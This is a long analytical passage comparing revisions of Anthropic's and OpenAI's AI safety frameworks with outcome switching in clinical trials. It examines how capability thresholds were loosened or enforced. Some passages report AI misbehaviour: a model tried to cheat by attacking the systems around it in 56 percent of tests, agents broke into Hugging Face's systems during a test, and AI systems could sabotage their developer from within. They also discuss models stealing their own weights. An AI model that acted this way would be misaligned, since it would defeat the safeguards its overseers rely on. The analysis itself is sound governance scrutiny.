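Researchers can have good reasons to change the outcome a trial measures. Evans suggests asking where the new information came from, whether anyone has looked at the trial's results, and who is making the decision. A change is more credible if another trial's results prompted it than if the trial's own did. He considers the last question the most important. Doctors in a trial may form an impression of how a drug is working even when nobody has formally analyzed the data, so the company and its investigators may be poor judges. A monitoring committee that has seen interim results may be no better, so he suggests using an outside panel that hasn't seen them.

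CAPRICORN, a trial of the heart drug carvedilol, changed its primary outcome fairly carefully. The original outcome was death from any cause, but the monitoring committee noticed that fewer patients than expected were dying, so the trial would be too small to give a clear answer. According to *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations*, a review of published trials, the steering committee then added a second primary outcome, death or hospital admission for heart problems. It split the usual 5 percent allowance for false positives between the two, giving 4.5 percent to the new outcome and 0.5 percent to deaths. This gave the trial a second way to succeed but made the test on deaths stricter. A mortality result that chance would produce 3 percent of the time would have been a success under the original rule but not under the amended one.

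The same review describes a leukemia trial that changed its primary outcome with much less justification. Its researchers had planned to compare how many patients went into complete remission on each of two drugs. They switched to measuring how long patients lived without their disease getting worse, explaining that patients on one drug had responded poorly. They could have known this only by looking at each group's results separately.

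Even combined results can reveal something about each group. Evans notes that if a very high share of all patients respond, both groups must be doing fairly well. ICH E9, the international guidance on trial statistics, allows some of this risk. Researchers may refine their analysis plan after a blinded review of the data, but they must finalize it before breaking the blind.

Another approach is to write the conditions for a change into the protocol. Regulators, including the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), call a trial adaptive if its plan sets out in advance which features may change as results come in, and how. ISCHEMIA, a seven-year heart trial, had a similar provision. If too few patients died of heart disease or had heart attacks, an independent panel could extend the trial or change its primary outcome. In January 2018, eleven months before the expected end, the researchers changed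 the registered outcome to include three more kinds of event, such as hospital admission for heart failure. *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial* objects that a longer trial would have kept the original question intact. The researchers did not post the full protocol on ClinicalTrials.gov until February 2018, a month after the change. People relying on the registry therefore could not have read the provision before the change, which removes much of the benefit of writing it in advance.

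Statistical methods can't solve the problem on their own. *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* offers a way to control false positives when outside scientific opinion about which outcome to measure changes during a trial, as happened with Covid-19. The method's guarantee holds only if nothing observed in the trial influenced the decision to change the outcome.

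For changes that a trial's own results do prompt, Evans allows one exception. In a very large and long trial, researchers can use the early data to choose an outcome and then test it only on data they collect afterward. Otherwise a promising result may not count, as happened in the Physicians' Health Study. Aspirin seemed to prevent heart attacks in that trial, but the primary outcome was deaths, and the FDA declined to approve aspirin for preventing heart attacks on that basis. (Kaplan and Irvin list heart attacks as this trial's primary outcome and count it among their 17 early successes, which suggests how hard it is to reconstruct a plan that nobody registered.)

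Researchers have to declare any change, whatever the reason for it. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* says a trial report should list important changes made after the trial began and give the reasons for them, including any outcomes or analyses that were not in the plan. Under SPIRIT, the companion guideline for protocols, researchers should say beforehand how they will tell registries, ethics committees and others about changes. Evans also wants the report to state who made the decision and whether they had seen unblinded data.

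Readers learn from a declaration that a rule changed, but not how much the change matters. In his guide *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, the psychologist Daniël Lakens judges this by severity. A severe test of a claim is one that would probably show the claim to be wrong if it were wrong. Choosing the best of ten outcomes makes a test much less severe, because a useless drug would then look effective about 22 percent of the time instead of 2.5 percent.

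A deviation can also make a test more severe. The protocol for Study 329 didn't correct for testing several outcomes, so adding a correction later would have made it harder for a useless drug to pass. Sometimes researchers have to give up some severity to keep the test valid. If a questionnaire turns out not to measure depression, its results won't show whether a drug treats depression, however strictly the researchers follow the plan.

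### How far the comparison holds for AI

A drug company usually hopes to find an effect, whereas an AI developer with a model to release hopes to find none. Having many tests to choose from helps the developer because each one is another chance to miss a capability. Suppose a model has crossed a threshold, and five independent tests each have an 80 percent chance of detecting this. The chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 percent. With ten tests it is 89 percent. A developer that could decide afterward which test counts would usually find one that clears the model. Small or sloppy tests also help the developer, but they make it harder for a drug company to show a real benefit.

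Side effects are the closest medical parallel to dangerous AI capabilities, because trial sponsors, like AI developers, would rather not find them. Chan and colleagues found that researchers in a typical Danish trial reported incomplete results for 65 percent of harm outcomes and 50 percent of benefit outcomes.

Blinding is hard to reproduce in AI capability testing. It works in a clinical trial because there are at least two groups and someone can hide which is which. Uplift trials also have two groups, so Hong and colleagues could lower their bar for the virus task without knowing which group that would favor. But most capability tests produce one score for one model, so there are no group labels to hide. A developer could instead keep the scores from the people who write its thresholds, but those people probably use the model at work every day and would still have the informal impressions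 that worry Evans.

His exception for later data resembles the rule that a threshold's new wording applies only to later models, while a pending model is judged by the old wording. That rule protects less than its medical equivalent because a developer can often guess roughly how its next model will score, while nobody knows how the next group of patients will respond.

Perhaps the most important difference is that a threshold commits a developer to act, while a trial outcome only supports a claim. Disclosure is therefore a weaker remedy for changes to thresholds. Readers who learn that researchers switched outcomes can discount the claim, which repairs much of the damage. If a developer discloses that it loosened a threshold, readers can think less of the decision, but the model is already on the market without the safeguard. Developers also have more good reasons to revise, because a trial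 ends but a safety framework has to cover new models and new threats indefinitely. Evans's advice that changes to primary outcomes should be uncommon would probably be too strict for thresholds.

The history of clinical trials also gives little reason to rely on rules that nobody enforces. The FDA used its power to refuse approval for a use of aspirin. Journals that endorsed CONSORT could have insisted that authors declare their changes, but most of the time they didn't. AI developers generally judge their own results and don't need a regulator to agree before each release, so their position is closer to that of the journals.

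AI developers can adopt several of the trial rules without blinding or a regulator. A developer can define a threshold precisely enough that two people would score the same model the same way, publish it before testing, and say in advance what evidence would lead to a change. If it changes the threshold, it can explain why and say who had already seen which scores. It can also practice dual reporting by giving a model's result under both the old and the new wording. Le Noury and colleagues did something similar when they worked out how paroxetine had performed under its trial's original protocol. GSK has said that it doesn't consider the 2001 article false or misleading, but readers can now see that the drug failed by the criteria GSK had originally set, without having to settle that question.

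## Anthropic's early revisions, 2024 to 2025

Outsiders can compare Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy with its earlier versions, much as Chan and colleagues compared articles with trial protocols. Anthropic published version 1.0 in September 2023 and rewrote the policy as version 2.0 in October 2024. It then amended the policy in March and May 2025, before releasing its model Claude Opus 4 on 22 May.

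The policy centers on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic's 2023 models were at ASL-2. ASL-3 required much stronger protection against theft of a model's weights and stronger barriers to misuse.

### The 2023 replication threshold

Under version 1.0, a model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of autonomous replication. Anthropic set a numerical threshold only for autonomous replication, which was 50 percent success on tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours.

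It listed five such tasks, including building a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys, writing a worm that spreads to badly protected computers, and adding a feature to open-source software. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. This made the test quite sensitive, since a model with a one-in-fifteen chance of success per try would pass a given task about half the time. Anthropic reasoned that developers could probably soon improve a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time.

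If a model reached the threshold before the ASL-3 security measures were ready, Anthropic had to pause training. It could then conclude that the test had been too cautious, but it had to write new tests and update the policy before resuming.

### A threshold becomes a checkpoint

In version 2.0, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that no longer required a pause. A model would reach it when it could do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software engineering tasks without help. By then, the company would "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 security standard. It would also publish an update and start testing for a new, higher threshold, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up AI progress.

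Anthropic wrote in its change log that the old threshold had been provisional, and that it now believed these abilities, at the level it first considered, did not require ASL-3. It gave no evidence for this in the log, but version 1.0 offers some support. In that version, Anthropic had already written that an ASL-3 model would be unlikely to survive in the real world, or to get past even simple security designed to stop it from stealing its own weights, and that the main danger was a person stealing the model and misusing it. Anthropic gave this reasoning before any later model had been scored. The threshold was also hard to interpret. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think tank's comparison of company policies with government guidance, calls the 50 percent boundary "difficult to quantify in terms of societal risk".

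That is a reason to replace the threshold, but not specifically to raise it. The revision also does badly on the test of whether any result would trigger a duty under the new wording but not the old. Anthropic says that a model below the checkpoint can't have reached the research threshold, so almost any model that triggers ASL-3 for autonomy under version 2.0 would also have triggered it under version 1.0. Anthropic did attach a heavier duty to the higher threshold, because it expected to need a strong argument that the model would not pursue harmful goals of its own.

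No tested model had crossed the old threshold when Anthropic changed it. Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety commitments, acknowledged this in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), although he criticized the company on other points. The change therefore did not immediately delay any safeguards. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 anyway in May 2025, as a precaution over biological weapons, so the revision could have delayed those safeguards by about seven months at most. To tell whether it did, outsiders would need to know how the models Anthropic trained in between scored on the old test.

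### From fixed tests to an argued case

Under version 1.0, Anthropic's board approved specific tests, and a high enough score triggered the next level. Version 2.0 required Anthropic to make an affirmative case, a written argument backed by evidence, that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold. Anthropic said that tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

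This makes the burden of proof stricter, and it led Anthropic to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 because the company could not clearly rule out the risk. But Anthropic now judges whether its own argument is good enough, and outsiders can no longer compare a score with a published number.

Stein-Perlman objected that the procedure was little more than a decision by the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and he wanted outside auditors. An Anthropic employee replied that he knew of no third party that could currently do such an audit. A commenter from METR answered that the companies' willingness to share access and information limited audits more than METR's capacity did. Stein-Perlman later agreed that committing to specific safeguards in advance would waste effort, but he still thought that strong versions of the flexible approach required external auditing.

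Anthropic changed its fixed tests before it dropped them. When it released version 2.0 of its policy, it listed four ways it had fallen short of the policy over the first year. One was replacing the five autonomy tasks without updating the policy, although the text could be read as requiring an update. Anthropic argued that the new tasks were a better test of work that takes two to eight hours.

Stein-Perlman thought this admission understated the problem. He read version 1.0 to mean that a model that passed half the tasks was by definition at ASL-3. In its report on an earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic had called the same score a "yellow line", which sounded like only a warning. He concluded that the company was ignoring its own threshold and should have raised it openly.

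An Anthropic employee who had worked on the update replied that a yellow line was internal jargon for the score at which the company could no longer rule out a dangerous ability, and so had to move to the next level. Another reader found the text confusing because the main policy defined the threshold by "the tasks listed" in an appendix, while the appendix called the five tasks examples and placeholders that would almost certainly change. On that reading, the threshold was 50 percent success on tasks of this general kind. Stein-Perlman accepted this, withdrew the accusation and corrected it wherever he had made it publicly.

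The reader who defended Anthropic on the wording still thought the five tasks made a poor warning test, because such a small sample can easily miss a capable model. A model that could pass 60 percent of all such tasks would have about a 32 percent chance of passing two or fewer out of five chosen at random. Even Stein-Perlman, who reads these documents closely, couldn't tell from the text whether Anthropic had moved its threshold or only improved a test.

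### The buffer and the calendar

Anthropic had designed its original tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. It measured progress in effective compute, roughly the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better training methods. The tests were supposed to trigger at about one sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous (the "6x buffer"). Anthropic would test again after every fourfold increase, so a model that narrowly avoided triggering the tests could reach at most four sixths of the dangerous level before the next round.

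In version 2.0, Anthropic kept the fourfold interval but dropped the buffer. If its tests now triggered at half the dangerous level, a model just below that point could be at twice the dangerous level by the next round. To reduce this risk, Anthropic promised to forecast informally how much its models would improve between tests. Its Responsible Scaling Officer may also limit further training when a model is barely below a threshold.

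The buffer was another of the four shortfalls Anthropic admitted. The company said that its tests in one area had not been explicitly designed to establish a sixfold margin, because nobody could yet predict such margins confidently. That is a fair reason to stop claiming a precise number but a weaker one for requiring no minimum margin, since a developer that can't measure its safety margin would ordinarily want a larger one or more frequent tests.

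In version 2.0, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Version 1.0 had set the shorter interval to catch improvements made after a model's initial training, and it also required tests after each fourfold increase. Anthropic had finished its most recent round three days late. It said the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of testing well, which is plausible, but a grace period of a week or two would have covered the delay.

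The new interval can also stretch beyond six months. Anthropic said only that it would "routinely" check whether six months had passed. Stein-Perlman, who thought six months was fine for the time being, pointed out that Anthropic could check after five and a half months, find nothing due, and not check again until seven and a half. Under the policy, testing and a decision should ideally take about another month, so a gap of eight and a half months would be consistent with the text.

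The remaining shortfall was that some tests had left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic said it would track these gaps. In each of the other three cases, it rewrote the rule it had failed, or arguably failed, to meet. It said all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, and one lesson it drew was that its policies needed more flexibility.

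### A wider exception for rivals

The change log for version 2.0 omits one loosening. In version 1.0, Anthropic said it might substantially loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. In a footnote to version 2.0, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would do so while acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to regulate.

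Stein-Perlman set out both wordings and thought the idea behind the footnote was fine. But the new condition is much easier to meet, because an ordinary competitor could meet it and Anthropic no longer has to consult a government first. In the log, Anthropic mentions changes to its procedural commitments but not this one.

### Version 2.1 and the next level's tests

Anthropic originally promised to define ASL-4, and the tests that would warn of it, before training any ASL-3 model. This was meant to ensure that it always knew what the next danger looked like before building a model that might pose it. It began to weaken this promise in version 2.0, promising only to set the ASL-4 thresholds and assess a model against them before deploying it. Anthropic didn't mention the change in that version's log, but a commenter on Stein-Perlman's post noticed it.

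In version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, Anthropic explicitly dropped the promise. It said that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so defining a whole level in advance would add needless complexity. Instead, it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

This explanation justifies rewording the promise more than dropping it. Anthropic could have abandoned levels and still promised to publish warning tests for each threshold before training a model that might reach it. The explanation also concerns administrative convenience and does not address the threat.

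The same version added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programs develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the research threshold in two. The minimum security standard rose from ASL-3 to ASL-4 for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. The minimum stayed at ASL-3 for models that could automate an entry-level researcher's work, but Anthropic removed an earlier statement that it expected to need a higher standard. By the time Anthropic released Opus 4, it had published which abilities would require ASL-4, but not the warning tests it had originally promised.

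Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* made this criticism on the day of the release. A company spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 rewrite. Anthropic later added that its current policy defined thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original commitment had also covered the tests, and asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson answered that Anthropic has a defined process for changes that includes board approval.

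It is only partly fair to say that Anthropic made this change "quietly." As a reader told Obsolete, the change appeared in the policy's change log. But in its shorter online summary, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment to reconsider thresholds without mentioning the promise it replaced.

### Version 2.2 and the insiders

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Since version 2.0, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (roughly, skilled employees working for a foreign government). Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

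The new definition of "sophisticated" depends on access, not skill. It includes anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard no longer requires Anthropic to guard against these people, who are the best placed to steal the weights, though it still requires protection against other employees.

Anthropic's reason concerns the threat. It said the biological danger at this level comes from many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably defeats the model's safeguards) than from theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they add little risk. Anthropic said the main worry at the lower of its two research thresholds is that AI systems will sabotage the company from within, which generally doesn't depend on theft either.

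The argument from the number of employees is weak because one thief could post the weights online and give any number of people an unguarded model, so a small group of potential thieves isn't necessarily a small risk. The argument about sabotage is also too broad, since it would count against requiring the ASL-3 security standard at that threshold at all, and Anthropic still requires it there.

The timing is also suspicious, because Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic activated ASL-3. But engineers preparing to meet a standard for the first time could also find honest reasons to change it. Anthropic doesn't say in the log whether its controls already met the earlier standard, so outsiders can't tell whether the change removed an obstacle to the release.

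### Which way the changes went

| Version | Change | Direction | Followed a missed requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Replication threshold becomes a checkpoint | Looser | No |
| 2.0 | New threshold for automated AI research | Tighter, with heavier duties at a higher level | No |
| 2.0 | Argued case replaces fixed tests | Mixed | Arguably: Anthropic had replaced the placeholder tasks without a policy update |
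| 2.0 | Sixfold buffer dropped | Looser | Yes: tests in one area were not designed to establish it |
| 2.0 | Test interval doubled to six months | Looser | Yes: one round ran three days late |
| 2.0 | Wider exception for rivals' behavior | Looser | No |
| 2.1 | New weapons threshold | Tighter | No |
| 2.1 | Research threshold split in two | Mixed | No |
| 2.1 | Promise of next-level tests dropped | Looser | No, but the duty was about to fall due |
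| 2.2 | More insiders excluded from the security standard | Looser | None disclosed |

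## OpenAI's 2025 rewrite and its later application

OpenAI replaced most of its framework at once, whereas Anthropic revised its policy in steps. OpenAI published the first version as a beta in December 2023 and version 2 on 15 April 2025, just before it released its o3 model.

In the beta, OpenAI (2023) rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in each of four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Each model got two ratings per area, one with safeguards and one without. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated Medium or below with safeguards, and would keep developing it only if it rated High or below. The company called its levels "speculative". Any team that wanted to change the framework had to submit the proposed wording with a summary of the evidence for and against it.

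### From four levels to two

OpenAI dropped Low and Medium from version 2 because, according to its change log, they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". That may be true of Low, but a dangerous model had needed a Medium rating with its safeguards on before OpenAI could release it. Dropping Medium therefore required a new release rule, which allows OpenAI to release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

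OpenAI had a good reason to abandon the old rule. To get the rating with safeguards, it would have run the same capability tests on a model trained to refuse dangerous requests. Such a model scores low because it refuses, even if a user could get around the refusals with a jailbreak. Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), called this method "totally inadequate", and OpenAI itself called it flawed. The flaw existed regardless of how any particular model scored. In version 2, OpenAI said it would instead write a Safeguards Report explaining how a model could cause severe harm, what would prevent it and how well those measures work.

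The new rule does not quantify "sufficiently". Stein-Perlman thought the new structure was more sensible, but he complained that the standard tells readers very little, because sufficiently minimizing the risk would be right for any dangerous ability. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz first described the new rule as "a rather large retreat on the commitments", then conceded that it works much like the old one, because both let OpenAI release a dangerous model if its safeguards are good enough.

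He missed the lower levels for a different reason. They had helped readers follow a model's progress toward High. Under version 2, a model can go from harmless to almost High without its official level changing.

### Persuasion and the five criteria

OpenAI also introduced five criteria for the risks it tracks, which must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Net new means that nobody could have caused the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021. The last criterion excludes harms that both build up slowly and can be repaired.

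Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement met the criteria. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats, autonomous replication, and long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction) to a list of research categories, which it studies without setting High or Critical thresholds. It removed persuasion from the framework.

In the beta, a model reached High in persuasion if it could match "a country-wide change agent", and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI said it dropped the category because it already prohibited the use of its products for political manipulation, investigated influence operations, and thought many of the problems needed a response from society as a whole. It also said persuasion didn't fit the criteria, and referred to its definition of severe harm without explaining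 how persuasion fell short of it.

These reasons suit the lower levels much better than the top one. In the beta, OpenAI had described Critical persuasion as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", and such a weapon could presumably kill thousands of people. Mowshowitz thought only the last criterion could exclude persuasion, and he didn't think it did. He argued that people might never reverse the harm from a very persuasive model because the model would have persuaded them not to.

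Stein-Perlman thought the removal was right, although he was somewhat worried about manipulation and deception. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change for *Fortune* under a headline that OpenAI "no longer sees" mass manipulation as a critical risk. The headline slightly overstates the change, since OpenAI promised to handle the risk elsewhere.

OpenAI's framework no longer requires it to hold back a model because of a high persuasion score, and the company cited no new evidence about persuasion when it removed the category. It published the removal in the same document as its criteria for tracking a capability, so outsiders can't tell whether it chose the criteria first. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation later that year.

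### New wording for High and Critical

OpenAI now defines High as an ability that significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical as one that opens an unprecedented route to severe harm. It also rewrote the thresholds in each area.

| Threshold | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, High | Develops "high-value exploits against hardened targets", or carries out an attack from a detailed plan | Removes bottlenecks, for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | Unclear |
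| Cybersecurity, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Does so "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | Easier to trigger |
| Self-improvement, High | Does open-ended research tasks that are "a significant step" toward self-improvement | Equals giving every researcher a "mid-career research engineer assistant" | Unclear |
| Self-improvement, Critical | Can "conduct AI research fully autonomously" | Is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or speeds up progress fivefold for several months | Harder to trigger |

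The cybersecurity rows leave out a second way to reach Critical, which OpenAI barely changed. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

The new Critical wording is stricter, although Mowshowitz considered the cybersecurity thresholds "essentially unchanged". A model that could break into many important systems would trigger the duty under the 2025 wording but might not under the 2023 wording, which required a model to be able to break into all software projects. Probably no model could do that, and a developer could always point to a project that its model had failed to break into.

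OpenAI loosened the Critical threshold for self-improvement. In the beta, its example of fully autonomous research was a model that finds and validates a way to halve the computing power needed for training. Such a model need not be a superhuman scientist. The other route to Critical comes very late, as Mowshowitz pointed out. OpenAI's example of a fivefold speedup is a new generation of model every four weeks, so a model that kept this up for three months would have produced about three generations before OpenAI was sure that it had crossed the threshold. (He acknowledged that OpenAI meant this as a backstop.)

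The beta also counted a model as Critical if it could survive and copy itself in the wild, or steal its own weights under current security. OpenAI moved autonomous replication to the research categories because its threat model was "not yet sufficiently mature". Mowshowitz disagreed, citing RepliBench, a new benchmark that he read as showing that models were close to this ability. He thought the cybersecurity threshold still covered a model that could steal its own weights.

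He was only partly right to think OpenAI had strengthened the biology and chemistry thresholds. The fixed 2021 baseline does help, but a model that let anyone create a known threat was Critical in the beta and is only High under version 2. A model that helps an expert create a new but fairly weak threat was High in the beta, and version 2 has no threshold for it.

OpenAI also reduced what it requires at the High threshold. The beta's release limit applied in every area, but version 2's only specific requirement for High self-improvement is protection against theft. Stein-Perlman didn't think the High threshold was set too high, but he tentatively wanted it to trigger safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend.

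OpenAI disclosed some of these changes in its log, including the removal of persuasion, the lower priority for safety drills, and the new clause on rivals' releases. The log does not show that OpenAI raised the Critical threshold for self-improvement, dropped a rule to test models whenever effective compute more than doubled, or ended the requirement to present evidence against a proposed change.

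Version 2 also omits the beta's promise that independent third parties would audit OpenAI's evaluations. Instead, OpenAI works with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and if such evaluators are available. Stein-Perlman found this "weaker but more honest" because, in his view, OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise.

### An unclear trigger

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that safeguards required at that level were missing. OpenAI answered that the wording of its framework was ambiguous.

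The wording on misalignment is ambiguous. In version 2, OpenAI lists what it must do when a model reaches High in cybersecurity, including putting safeguards against misalignment in place before "large-scale internal deployment". This requirement doesn't depend on the model's other capabilities. But in the neighboring column, which explains the risk, OpenAI describes the danger of a model escaping its controls as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. So a reader could conclude that every High model needs these safeguards, or that only a High model with long-range autonomy does.

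The ambiguity was already there when version 2 came out, ten months before GPT-5.3-Codex, so OpenAI didn't invent it to defend that model. Stein-Perlman wrote at the time that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, and added in footnotes that it might do so only in combination with long-range autonomy. But OpenAI had those ten months to clarify the text.

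The two readings put the burden of proof on different sides. If the duty covers every High model, OpenAI has to show that each one is safe to use internally, which it may do by showing that the model can't act autonomously. If the duty covers only models with long-range autonomy, it doesn't begin until someone finds that ability, so a model that nobody tests for it never triggers the duty. Stein-Perlman also noted that it wasn't clear whether or when OpenAI would test for the research categories.

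The broader reading seems more natural, because a reader would expect the list of duties to include any condition on them. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a similar argument applies here, since OpenAI wrote the rule and benefits from the narrower reading. Even under the broader reading, whether the safeguards were missing also depends on how widely OpenAI used the model internally and what protections it had.

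If OpenAI had instead added the words "if the model also has long-range autonomy" to its list of duties that February, the practical result would have been the same as adopting the narrower reading. But the change would have faced two checks that a developer avoids by reinterpreting the existing words. The Safety Advisory Group would have had to review it, and outsiders could have compared the two versions and asked why the company had made the change just as its first High model arrived.

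### Astra reaches Critical

Six months later, OpenAI applied the framework much more strictly. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused all internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access.

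OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the company's new security standards. A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, as was the largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

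The threshold caused only some of this. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, although Astra wasn't involved in the break-in. The burdens that clearly came from the threshold were smaller. OpenAI required its strictest security for Astra and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools.

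OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, named Astra the company's first Critical model. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

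A company trying to avoid this decision could have argued that one browser and one operating system aren't "many" critical systems. Under the 2023 wording, the argument would have been even easier, since nothing OpenAI published shows that Astra can break into all software projects. That would have left only the other route to Critical, a novel attack from a general goal. The tightening that Mowshowitz overlooked in 2025 therefore probably made the decision harder to avoid.

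A Critical rating also advertises a model's power, and the Hugging Face break-in had made it awkward for OpenAI to seem lax. Even so, the company enforced a threshold against its own model and accepted a delay.

### What Critical required

Version 2 required OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet "a Critical standard". It also required safeguards that sufficiently minimized the risk during development, regardless of the company's release plans.

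But OpenAI had left the safeguard standard for Critical undefined. The framework's appendix gives examples of safeguards for High only, and the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Unlike Anthropic's original promise about ASL-4, this was only an expectation, and OpenAI didn't fulfill it. When it designated Astra, OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 framework.

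Instead, OpenAI described its requirements in blog posts while it was preparing Astra for release. Some were concrete. If monitoring flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, for example, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Others left plenty of room for judgment. Safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra for serious attacks, and the model must meet "a very high standard for alignment".

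OpenAI continued some Astra training and testing under the stricter controls, and on 28 August it restarted its large training run for future versions of the model. It announced the Critical designation four days later. Whether this complied with version 2 depends on when the duty to halt began and whether the new security requirements counted as a Critical standard. On 7 August OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule Critical out, so it could argue that the duty hadn't yet begun. By 28 August it had the new requirements in place, but outsiders had no published standard to compare them with.

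OpenAI also judged for itself that the safeguards were good enough for release. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker had an 8.5 percent chance of success on each of five independent attempts, at least one would succeed about 36 percent of the time. (Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other layers of protection, including classifiers that look for abuse and limits on who gets Astra's most advanced abilities.)

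To test alignment, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. But Stein-Perlman had objected in 2025 that behavioral tests can't provide strong evidence that a model isn't scheming, because a scheming model might misbehave too rarely for any test to catch it.

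Although OpenAI didn't change the Critical threshold when Astra reached it, it wrote much of the missing standard when it already had the model. The standard may be good, but outsiders would have more reason to trust it if OpenAI had published it in 2025, before it knew which safeguard requirements Astra could meet.

### The promised rewrite

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. In a post that day, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets new laws, but said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". As of the end of November 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have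 published a version 3, so there is no new wording to compare.

OpenAI's practices have since changed. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, the company said that it now uses safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and that a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use, and from there to release. It had also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

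These practices seem stricter than version 2, but OpenAI could relax them without revising its framework. It is also unclear whether OpenAI has loosened its review requirement or only described it imprecisely. Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results of every covered model before release, but OpenAI wrote in November that the group "may" review its decisions.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that AI developers share a set of capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. Perplexity is a numerical measure, unlike the phrase "sufficiently minimize". But it measures general ability, so developers would still need other evidence to decide which score is dangerous.

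## Google DeepMind's redefined levels and added warning levels

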